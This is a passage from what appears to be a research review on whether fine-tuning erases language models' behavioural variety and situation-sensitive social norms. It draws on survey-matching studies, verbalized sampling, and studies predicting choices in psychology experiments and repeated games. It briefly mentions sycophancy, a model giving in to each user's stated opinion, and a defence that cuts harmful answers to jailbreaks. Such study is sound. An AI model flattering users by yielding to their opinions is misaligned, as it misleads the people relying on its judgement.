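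Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by preventing the model's activations from moving too far from those typical of the Assistant character. With the best settings, harmful answers to jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. So keeping a model in one character need not make it tactless. The result also gives developers a reason to restrict the activations further, which might make the other characters harder for users to reach.

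### Getting the variety back

If the other voices survive fine-tuning, a model whose answers have become uniform should still be able to produce varied ones. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that each answer still contains much of the variety. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, collecting five answers per prompt from each model.

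The chat model's answers were much more alike. On the controversial questions, two of its answers to the same question shared 36 per cent of their distinct word stems on average, compared with 17 per cent for the base model. But the chat answers averaged 412 words, and the base answers 37. The base model usually argued for yes or for no, while most chat answers presented both sides. Lake and colleagues call this a move towards Overton pluralism, in which one answer sets out the range of reasonable views. Using GPT-4 as a judge, they found that when a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, the addition was usually unhelpful. Variety across repeated answers, which distributional pluralism requires, did decline.

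Lake and colleagues then tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model by prompting it with similar questions that the chat model had answered. The closest of five attempts overlapped with the chat model's answer by 0.33 on the open-ended requests and 0.31 on the controversial questions. Two of the chat model's own answers overlapped by 0.34 and 0.36 on average. The test favors the base model, because it compares the best of five attempts with an average and the prompt included a summary of the answer to be reproduced. Like URIAL, it tests whether the base model can imitate the assistant, so it cannot show what the assistant has kept from the base model.

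Combining several views in one answer works well for a question about time management but badly for one about conduct, because a person has to choose one way to act. A letter that is jaunty in its first paragraph, formal in its second and mournful in its third wouldn't suit any host. The chat model could offer three separate drafts, but the user would then have to know which one to send.

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a way to get distinct drafts from a tuned model. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, and can then pick one at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the lost variety to raters' preference for typical text. They argue that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces a varied list because that is the most typical reply. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet directly for an American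 state, it kept naming California and Texas. When they used this method instead, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to the frequency of each state's name in a large pretraining corpus.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of direct requests. The researchers also followed Tulu 3 70B through its training, scoring the variety of its poems by how much they differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. After DPO, direct requests scored 10.8 per cent. Verbalized sampling scored about 30 per cent both before and after DPO, or two-thirds of the base model's figure. With this prompt, preference fine-tuning barely reduced variety, and the remaining shortfall had appeared by the end of SFT. The full 45.4 per cent may not be worth recovering, since some of a base model's variety comes from irrelevant text, as Lake and colleagues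 found with their questions.

It is less clear that the stated probabilities matter. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different the jokes in a pair were, from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a simple request for five jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent coverage with the plain request and 87.2 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Most of the gain may come from asking for more than one answer. That makes the recovery more impressive, because almost any user could do it.

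### Variety is not judgement

None of these recovery results shows that a tuned model can still match the norm to the situation. A model that chose at random among the three openings in the invented letters would produce varied openings, but it would offer condolences to about a third of the friends who were giving parties. The loss view is about differences between situations, and researchers can restore variety within each situation without restoring those differences.

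Verbalized sampling could provide a better test if a researcher gave the model two invitations, one to a party and one to a funeral meal, and asked for five refusals of each, with probabilities. A model that still had the norm would give refusals with condolences a high probability for the funeral meal and almost none for the party. If both lists contained the same mixture, the model could still write condolences but would not be matching them to the occasion.

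Dierking and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in models they had trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement. The models got worse at recognising the opposing view as training went on. When they failed to take that view on request, it was mostly because they couldn't, and rarely because they wouldn't. This counts against the claim that fine-tuning leaves everything else in place, at least when training is so one-sided.

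But further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to follow such instructions and mostly preserved the new default. This suggests that much of the underlying knowledge had survived, although the recognition questions came with correct answers, so the models may have relearned part of the distinction.

### Defaults that nobody overrides

Even if every norm survives fine-tuning, one that the model doesn't apply in its reply helps the user no more than one that was erased. Suppose a student from abroad is invited to a funeral meal and asks a chatbot for a polite refusal, without mentioning the funeral. She gets a cheerful paragraph and sends it. A better prompt would have produced a better letter, but to write one she would have needed to know that mourning calls for a different tone, and she was relying on the chatbot for that knowledge.

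People who already know the norm are best able to override a bad default, but they need the help least. Verbalized sampling has a similar limitation, because a user who sees nothing wrong with the first answer has no reason to ask for four more.

The distinction matters more to developers. If the norm survives fine-tuning, the maker of an email program can tell the model to read the invitation and match its occasion, and every user's letters should improve the same day. If the model can no longer tell a funeral from a party, that instruction will achieve little, and someone will have to retrain the model.

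## Opinion surveys before and after fine-tuning

Opinion polls can help test whether preference fine-tuning replaces a model's range of views with a single one. A poll records how thousands of people answered the same question, so researchers can compare the distribution of their answers with a model's. If the loss view is right, a base model should divide its answers among the options roughly as people do, and its tuned version should settle on one of them.

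### How researchers survey a model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced what became the standard method. They showed the model a question with lettered options, took the probability it gave to each letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, which gave a distribution over the answers from a single prompt.

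A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. This is a different task, because the model describes other people instead of giving its own answer. A model might correctly estimate that 60 per cent of people would answer yes, yet answer yes every time a researcher asks it the question.

Either method requires a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers is from people's. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions for each answer option. It equals the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. As an example with invented percentages, suppose a poll asks what people would do if a colleague invited them to the meal after his father's funeral and they already had plans.

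| | Change plans and go | Decline with condolences | Decline with a reason only | TVD from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Confident model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Cautious model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Uniform guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.27 |

The confident model's probabilities differ from people's answers by 30, 20 and 10 percentage points, and half the sum of these differences is 30 points, or 0.30. The model ranks all three options correctly, but it is further from people's answers than a guess that gives each option a third. On questions that divide people, a model can do fairly well on this measure by spreading its probability evenly, even if it has learned nothing about their opinions.

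TVD doesn't account for the order of the options, which matters on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone surveyed answered "a great deal", the TVD would be the same for a model that answered "a fair amount" as for one that answered "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how many steps along the scale the answers have to move.

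### The evidence that tuning narrows opinion

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) created 2,107 "silicon" individuals by giving GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey respondents by party, ethnicity, gender, income and age. For each individual, GPT-3 then generated words to describe Republicans and Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which models given a person's background reproduced some tendencies of that person's group, such as how it votes. These results fit the simulator view of base models.

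Santurkar and colleagues then tested nine models, some of them tuned, on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. They scored how closely each model's answers matched those of different groups, from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The largest base GPT-3 scored 0.801 against people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 against those earning $100,000 or more. OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, scoring 0.692 and 0.708, and was closer to the richer one. It typically gave a single option more than 99 per cent of the probability, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99 per cent. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups.

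The drop was much smaller at another developer, AI21 Labs. One of its models scored 0.825 when compared with the lowest earners, and a version tuned with human feedback scored 0.813. Santurkar and colleagues warn that companies' descriptions of their models were incomplete, so some supposed base models may already have had instruction training.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, say a model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. They argued that the pretraining objective encourages this and that alignment training does not. To test this, they compared the answers of base and tuned models with people's answers to international opinion polls and a personality questionnaire, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure that is zero for identical distributions.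 With Americans as the target, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B, and from 0.40 to only 0.42 for GPT-3.

On the personality questionnaire, GPT-3 changed in the opposite direction, from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this pair of models because OpenAI had withdrawn the originals, and the researchers could not confirm how the two replacements were related. They describe their results as an initial indication and call for larger experiments.

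Part of the narrowing may come from the questionnaire, because polls seldom allow the kind of two-sided answer that Lake and colleagues found typical of Llama 2's chat version. Some polls let people decline to answer, but the tuned models in OpinionQA rarely chose that option, with refusal rates as low as 1 or 2 per cent.

### Letters instead of opinions

A base model's answers can also resemble those of a divided population when the model hasn't learned how that population answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau questionnaire. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each base model spread its probability across the answers to about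 the same degree on both questions, whereas a model that had learned how the population answers would have spread it on the first and concentrated it on the second. The degree of spread varied much more between models than between questions.

Most of this came from the letters labelling the options. Every model favoured the option labelled "A", whatever that option was. A model that always gives "A" 80 per cent of the probability would seem to represent a mostly male population if "male" were listed first, and a mostly female one if the order were reversed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models favoured "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models favoured "I".

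To remove the bias, they presented each question with its options in many orders and averaged the probability of each answer. The model that always favours "A" would then come out at 50–50. The real base models were also close to uniform on every question, regardless of size or pretraining data. All the models, including the tuned ones, were closer to a uniform guess than to the answers of the American population or of any single state. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to people's than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, also found large effects of answer order in Llama 2 models.

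This gives a simpler explanation for some of the earlier results. A model whose answers are close to uniform will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they repeated their analysis on the polls that OpinionQA uses. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were poor, politically moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and these groups had the most evenly spread answers. The over-65s and the widowed, whom all the models matched badly, had the least evenly spread answers.

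The apparent pluralism of a base model can therefore be noise, and a fall in pluralism after tuning can be partly a loss of noise. The tuned models preferred "A" about as strongly as the base models did, but after the correction their answers varied much more from question to question than the base models' answers. This is some evidence against the loss view, because it suggests that tuning made the models more responsive to the content of the questions. Tuning did not consistently make the models more accurate, and it clearly brought their answers closer to the census only among the largest models.

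### Replies to the objection

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different option orders and prompts, and report that their results held. The tuned models' low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to one particular ordering. The repeated analysis is weaker evidence about individual answers, because a model that always chose "A" might get a similar average score in any order.

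Another reply is that a survey question alone doesn't tell a base model whom to imitate, including basic facts such as the person's sex and income. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon and colleagues (2024) put a life story written by a language model before each question, and chose the stories so that the imagined respondents matched a target population. The resulting answers were closer to people's answers in three Pew surveys than those produced by earlier methods. *Anamnesis* (2026), a software platform built on this work, samples its life stories from base models.

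Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results when they added a little context, either by telling models to answer as if they lived in an American household or by using an interview format. They accept Argyle and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 could predict some of a real person's answers to an election survey fairly well from that person's other answers. But when they had other models fill in the same survey from the beginning, without any human answers, a simple classifier could distinguish the models' answers from real people's more than 99 per cent of the time. So a base model may use details about a person well, yet be unable to produce a realistic population without them. The loss view relies mainly on the first ability, because a refusal to a grieving family depends on details in the invitation.

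The question format may also be at fault. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models favour "A" because they have not yet learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. If so, the test failed to measure whatever the models knew, and their uniform answers are not evidence of ignorance. But such a test also cannot show that base models held norms that fine-tuning could erase.

### SimBench

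Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, carried out a much larger comparison. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models. The score for a question is

100 × (1 − model's TVD from people / uniform guess's TVD from people).

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the funeral-meal poll, the cautious model would score 62.5 and the confident one −12.5. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance of a uniform guess across the dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero when people split exactly evenly.

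The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. The table gives the scores of some base models and their tuned versions. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Hu and colleagues also tested the checkpoints after SFT and after DPO.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | not given | not given | 27.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | not given | not given | 16.56 |
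| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |

The better base models probably contain some information about how people answer, although their scores are low. If they only preferred certain letters, regardless of what the options mean, their scores would on average fall below zero, unless people happened to prefer the options with those letters.

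Qwen2.5 72B's score rose from 13.34 to 27.61 after tuning, but Hu and colleagues used different methods for the base and tuned models. They read the base models' answers from token probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages. The change in method may account for some of the increase, which makes it weaker evidence against the view that fine-tuning erases context-sensitive norms.

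The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints generated percentages. DPO raised the score by about 30 points for the 13B model and by 8.5 for the 32B model, and lowered it by about 8 for the 7B model. So the two larger models described human disagreement better after preference fine-tuning, and they scored lowest at the SFT checkpoint.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from one

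Hu and colleagues tested several tuned models in two ways, by having them state percentages and by reading their token probabilities. Every model scored much higher when it stated percentages. Many of the token-probability scores were far below zero, which is worse than a uniform guess would score. The same tuned model can therefore describe tolerably well how people would divide on a question, even when its own choice of answer represents them poorly.

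The selection view predicts this combination, but a milder version of the loss view is also compatible with it. In that version, the model can no longer answer as someone in the minority would, but it can still report that a minority exists. That is enough for a researcher who wants to forecast a poll and can ask for percentages, but a company that uses a model to simulate a thousand customers, one conversation at a time, needs the conversations to vary.

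As with verbalized sampling, a program could produce varied answers by sampling at random from the stated percentages. This works for a question with four options, but for a letter of refusal, someone must first decide which kinds of letter to list, and a norm that the model leaves off the list will never appear in the answers.

### Where people agree and where they disagree

An average score also hides how the effect of tuning varies with disagreement among people. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, sorting questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew and reached zero near an entropy of 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score.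 For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. The invented funeral-meal poll has an entropy of 0.82, close to the point where the benefit disappears.

Hu and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between alignment and the simulation of diverse people. The letters problem suggests that the base models' answers may just be nearly uniform. A uniform guess goes from very inaccurate when everyone agrees to perfect when people divide evenly, so such a model will tend to beat a confident one on the most divisive questions. The crossing is real, but it doesn't by itself show that base models' answers reflect which questions divide people.

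Hu and colleagues split the effect of tuning in two to explain why it helps overall. They estimated that tuning reduced the normalised entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of their spread, by 0.11. They also estimated that, holding constant whether the model was tuned, the score was 15.60 points higher for each additional unit of entropy. Both estimates controlled for the dataset, the model family and how far people disagreed. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 1.74 points from reduced entropy. The rest of tuning's effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following and a better grasp of the group described in the prompt. The net effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

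The harmful part has a plausible mechanism, but the label on the helpful part is too strong. Only the tuned models stated percentages, so the +6.46 also includes any effect of that method. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of entropy to the RLHF objective. That explanation applies directly to the answers a model gives for itself, but they measured the tuned models' entropy from percentages the models stated about other people. A model that always gives the same answer for itself could still state an even split for other people. A tendency to answer confidently may carry over to these estimates, but the mathematics does not imply that it does.

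Other kinds of fine-tuning preserve the spread. Centaur, a Llama 3.1 70B model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54, between the base model's 1.21 and the ordinary tuned model's 16.56. Like a base model, it did better when people disagreed more. Skobelev and colleagues found similar evidence when they fine-tuned on survey answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers try to make a model's outputs match a distribution of human values.

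### Opinion spread and norms that vary by situation

Opinion surveys have the same limitation as the methods for recovering variety, because varied answers do not show that a model matches its answers to the situation. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of invitations from friends and from directors. One model writes informally to every friend and formally to every director, and another chooses its style by tossing a coin. Both write formally about half the time, so a measure that pools their replies gives them about the same score. A survey that asked only about directors would be more misleading, because the first model would write formally every time while the second would vary its style.

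*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly distinguishes the range of answers a model gives across users from how it responds to one user who has just stated an opinion. A model can offer a wide range of answers overall and still give in to each user.

A narrow spread of answers, as with text-davinci-003, is therefore good evidence that a model has a narrow default, but poor evidence that it has lost the norms that distinguish one situation from another. A wide spread in a base model is equally poor evidence that it had those norms. Choosing a population for comparison is also difficult. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether a model should match global users, a local community or experts, and points out that distributions shift over time and across contexts. For example, a national average may not reflect the norms for a funeral in one village.

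The part of SimBench that comes closest to varying the situation asks how people of a given age, religion or income would answer 6,343 items, chosen because groups differ on them. Tuning reduced the average TVD on these items from 0.300 to 0.246 for Qwen2.5 72B and from 0.324 to 0.247 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.362 for a uniform guess. The tuned models therefore described particular groups better than their base versions' token probabilities did, but a model could achieve part of this improvement by giving every group the same sensible average. Five leading tuned models all scored lower when asked about a specific group than about the general population on the same questions. The drop was 1.24 points for groups defined by gender and 9.91 for groups defined by how religious people were.

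Even a model that matched every opinion poll might do badly at predicting what people do when they have something to gain or lose. The best models in SimBench were better at predicting what people say in polls than which gamble they choose or whom they would save in a moral dilemma.

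## Human behaviour in experiments and games

Polls record what people say about themselves, whereas laboratory experiments record what they do, often with money at stake. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at predicting behaviour, experiments should show this more clearly than polls. Two large studies from 2026 that compared base and tuned models on such experiments both found that base models usually predict people's choices better, although one found that tuned models do better on some simple choices.

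### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201 for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). It contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, the person sees strings such as "seaplane" and "westscheme" and presses one key for real words and another for invented ones. Other experiments involve gambles, memory tests, moral dilemmas and games.

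The researchers gave each model the transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the person gave. They scored these probabilities the same way as the pretraining loss, so a lower score means a better fit.

Tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families matched human behaviour less closely than their base models did in almost every direct comparison. The researchers report the difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models also trained to process images.

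These effects are small, since researchers conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. But the effect was consistent. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the effect look smaller if some people are much harder to predict than others.

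The gap grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean newer tuned models predict people worse than older ones did.

Overconfidence may be part of the reason tuned models fit people's choices worse than base models do, but it can't be the whole reason. An overconfident model, like the one in the funeral-meal poll, can rank the options correctly and still fit people poorly. If overconfidence were the only problem, tuned models would name the right choice as often as base models. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that tuned models named the right choice less often.

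The format of the prompts doesn't explain the result either. The main comparison used plain transcripts, which might seem to favour base models, but the tuned models did even worse when the researchers put the transcripts into the chat format each one normally uses.

Much of Psych-201, however, has little to do with norms. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning, where a mistake such as taking "westscheme" for a word doesn't violate a social norm. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of language, and that reasoning training replaces human errors with correct answers. The gap also appeared in economic games and moral judgements, which are more relevant to norms, but the overall averages combine these with all the other experiments.

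### Personal information about the participant

Psych-201 also includes a result that fits poorly with the loss view. If base models have learned how conduct varies from person to person, they should predict someone's behaviour better when given details about that person. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The effect on prediction was negligible for both base and tuned models, with d ranging from −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02.

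The transcript may explain some of this. A record of a person's 50 choices between gambles gives a model better evidence of her attitude to risk than her nationality does. Any benefit from demographic details would then be greatest in the first few responses, and an average over the whole session would hide it. But the result also held in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

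This finding is consistent with Argyle and colleagues' success with short descriptions of voters, because a description can make a simulated group more realistic without improving predictions about any one member. The finding also doesn't cover the roles and occasions that many norms depend on. For example, knowing that a person's host is in mourning helps a great deal in predicting her next letter, even though knowing her nationality may do little to predict her next gamble. Still, this test doesn't support the claim that base models adjust their predictions to the person.

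### A repeated game, round by round

The other large study focuses on games in which people respond to each other over several rounds. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points in the version that people played in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022).

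| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Two players who care only about their own points will both defect in a single round and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

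Now suppose that Anna and Ben play ten rounds. Both cooperate in the first three and have 9 points each. In round four Ben defects, which takes him to 13 and leaves Anna on 9. The payoffs in round five are the same as in round one, but Anna is now much more likely to defect. If she defects while Ben goes back to cooperating, they are level at 13. In round six she might forgive him and cooperate again, or hold a grudge.

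Tit-for-tat is a strategy in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the properties he credited for success: never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy for the other player to understand.

To predict Anna's choices, a model has to use the history of the game as well as the payoffs. Someone who is asked what Anna should do in round five might recommend giving Ben another chance, and raters might well prefer that answer to one that recommends revenge. A model trained on such ratings could then predict cooperation when people are most likely to retaliate.

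People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. Montero-Porras and colleagues had some participants play 100 rounds with the same partner and others with changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports that people in these experiments cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones.

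### 120 pairs of models

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers, using more than 10,000 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining games, two players divided a sum of money, which usually lost value with each round of delay. In the persuasion games, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller's description of a product, and in the negotiation games, the players tried to agree on a price. The remaining games were ten-round versions of Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do something together but prefer different activities, like a couple choosing between football and ballet.

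The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's probabilities for the available choices and what people did. A correlation measures whether a model's probability rises and falls with people's behaviour, and is largely unaffected by whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. Suppose people cooperate 80 per cent of the time after a partner's cooperation and 30 per cent of the time after a defection, and the two situations are equally common. A model that predicts exactly these percentages has a correlation of 0.50 with the individual choices, because nobody can predict each choice with certainty. A model that predicts 95 and 90 per cent also has a correlation of 0.50. If a model predicts more cooperation after a defection than after cooperation, the correlation is −0.50.

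This makes the study more relevant to context-sensitive norms than most of the survey evidence. A tuned model that predicted everyone would be somewhat nicer would keep most of its correlation with human behaviour. It would do badly only if it were wrong about which situations make people more or less likely to cooperate.

The table shows how many times each kind of model had the higher correlation with people's choices. It also includes two sets of choices with no earlier rounds, one from single-round games and one from lotteries in which people chose between two gambles.

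| Task | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Single-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the multi-round games, base models outperformed their tuned counterparts in 213 of 235 comparisons. Some differences were large. For Olmo 3 32B, the correlation in bargaining was 0.44 for the base model and −0.14 for the tuned one, and in the repeated matrix games it was 0.48 and 0.16. The base models' advantage also tended to increase with model size.

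The 235 comparisons are about half of the 480 possible from 120 pairs and four kinds of game. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model gave less than 80 per cent of its probability to recognisable decisions such as "accept" and "reject". This is reasonable, because a model that gives its probability to other words hasn't really predicted a decision. They also excluded pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3. This second filter favours whichever kind of model reaches 0.3 more often. It keeps a pair with a base model at 0.35 and a tuned model at 0.10, but drops a pair with a base model at 0.20 and a tuned model at 0.28. Among the comparisons that passed the first filter, the second removed a quarter of the base models' wins and more than half of the tuned models' wins.

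Without filters, base models won 380 comparisons to 100, or 3.8 to 1, so their advantage is real but smaller than the headline figure. The pairs also aren't independent, since 32 of the 120 are Qwen models and a few base models appear more than once.

The researchers tried 14 versions of the prompt, including the original. In some, they told the model to predict what a participant had decided or to act as an outside observer. In others, they described a selfish player, a fair-minded one or one who followed gut feeling. Base models kept their advantage in the ten versions that left enough usable pairs. The other four either removed the dialogue from the history or replaced the prompt's structured ending, written in a computer data format, with looser wording. With the two loosest endings, the probability that models assigned to recognisable decisions fell from about 90 per cent to below 10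 per cent. The base models' advantage therefore depends on a prompt that makes clear what kind of word comes next.

The instruction to predict a participant's decision did not close the gap. This is some evidence against the selection view, because if tuning had only changed the default from predicting people to giving good advice, the instruction might be expected to bring the predictions back. But the researchers read the answer directly from token probabilities, and Hu and colleagues found in SimBench that tuned models represent people much better when asked to state percentages. Tuned models might therefore contain more information about how people play repeated games than this method shows.

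### Where tuned models do better

In the first round of three kinds of multi-round game, tuned models won more comparisons than base models: 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining lead is too large to put down to chance. From the second round onwards, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. The change was similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where tuned models won 20 of 32 comparisons in rounds one to three and base models won 93 of 116 in rounds four to seven.

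Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this pattern. Single-round games are textbook examples, so training may reinforce the textbook answer. People may also behave more as the textbook predicts when they have no reputation to build and nobody to punish. In the single-round games, people's choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were.

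The single-round result needs checking, however. The paper's appendix lists each model's correlation with people's choices, and for these games all the correlations are close to zero, with none above 0.16. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported 4.1 to 1 advantage for tuned models. If they are correct, neither kind of model was useful for predicting people's choices in these games.

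The lottery figures are more convincing, but they vary by model family. Tuning raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.61 for Gemma 7B and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.72 for Qwen2 72B. Tuning plausibly helps most when the base model has trouble with the question format, and helps less or does harm when the base model already predicts well.

The explanation that tuned models have a "normative bias" also combines a bias towards equilibrium play with a bias towards conduct that raters approve of, and these can conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, but raters would probably approve of cooperating. A model biased towards defection should make the opposite mistake from a model biased towards cooperation.

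Gao and Raffo ran small experiments with five models, most of them instruction-tuned, using the game that Montero-Porras and colleagues had given to people. Most of the models cooperated far more than people did, especially when told that their partner would change. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round. This may reflect a trained tendency to be nice, but the prompt labelled cooperation "B" and always listed it first, so it may instead reflect a bias toward that letter or position. The researchers also had no base versions of the models for comparison.

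GPT-4 erred in the other direction. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had it play ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round three. In the Battle of the Sexes, it failed to match a partner who alternated between the two options, as people often do. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

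These last results concern how a model plays, not how well it predicts people, but they suggest that tuning doesn't produce a uniform standard of niceness. They also show that a single relevant sentence considerably changed a tuned model's behaviour.

### Whether the models know a norm

The game results are good evidence that tuning often makes models worse at predicting what people do, and therefore weakens their grasp of descriptive norms in the kind of situation tested. They are much weaker evidence about injunctive norms. A base model that predicts Anna's retaliation might have learned that people consider retaliation fair, that they retaliate in anger although they disapprove of it, or only that one defection tends to follow another in records of games. Any of the three would lead the model to give retaliation the same probability in round five.

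A tuned model that predicts forgiveness may likewise have kept its knowledge of what people approve of, or even improved it. To find out, a researcher could show both models the first four rounds and also ask whether most people would think it acceptable for Anna to defect, and whether they would still think so if Ben had pressed the wrong button. The researcher could compare the models' answers with those of human judges. If the tuned model did as well as its base model, its poor predictions of play would not mean that it had lost the norm of reciprocity.

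Base models might have an advantage simply because they are good at continuing documents. Earlier rounds of a game and earlier responses in a Psych-201 transcript both give a model a pattern to extend. This would explain why base models do well in both studies, and why tuned models are competitive only when no history is available. This ability helps a model imitate a particular person, but a model could have it without knowing much about how people in general behave. The two studies also share some of their human data, including the repeated games of Akata and colleagues, so they don't confirm each other fully independently.

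Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning preserves the relevant knowledge and changes only which behaviour the model expresses. They reason that if tuning had damaged the models' abilities in general, tuned models would have done worse on every task, which they didn't. This counts against general damage, but success on one task doesn't show that the knowledge needed for another remains. A model could lose knowledge about grudges while keeping knowledge about lotteries. Neither study tested models immediately before and after preference fine-tuning, so the losses could also have occurred earlier in post-training.

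### Training a model on people's choices

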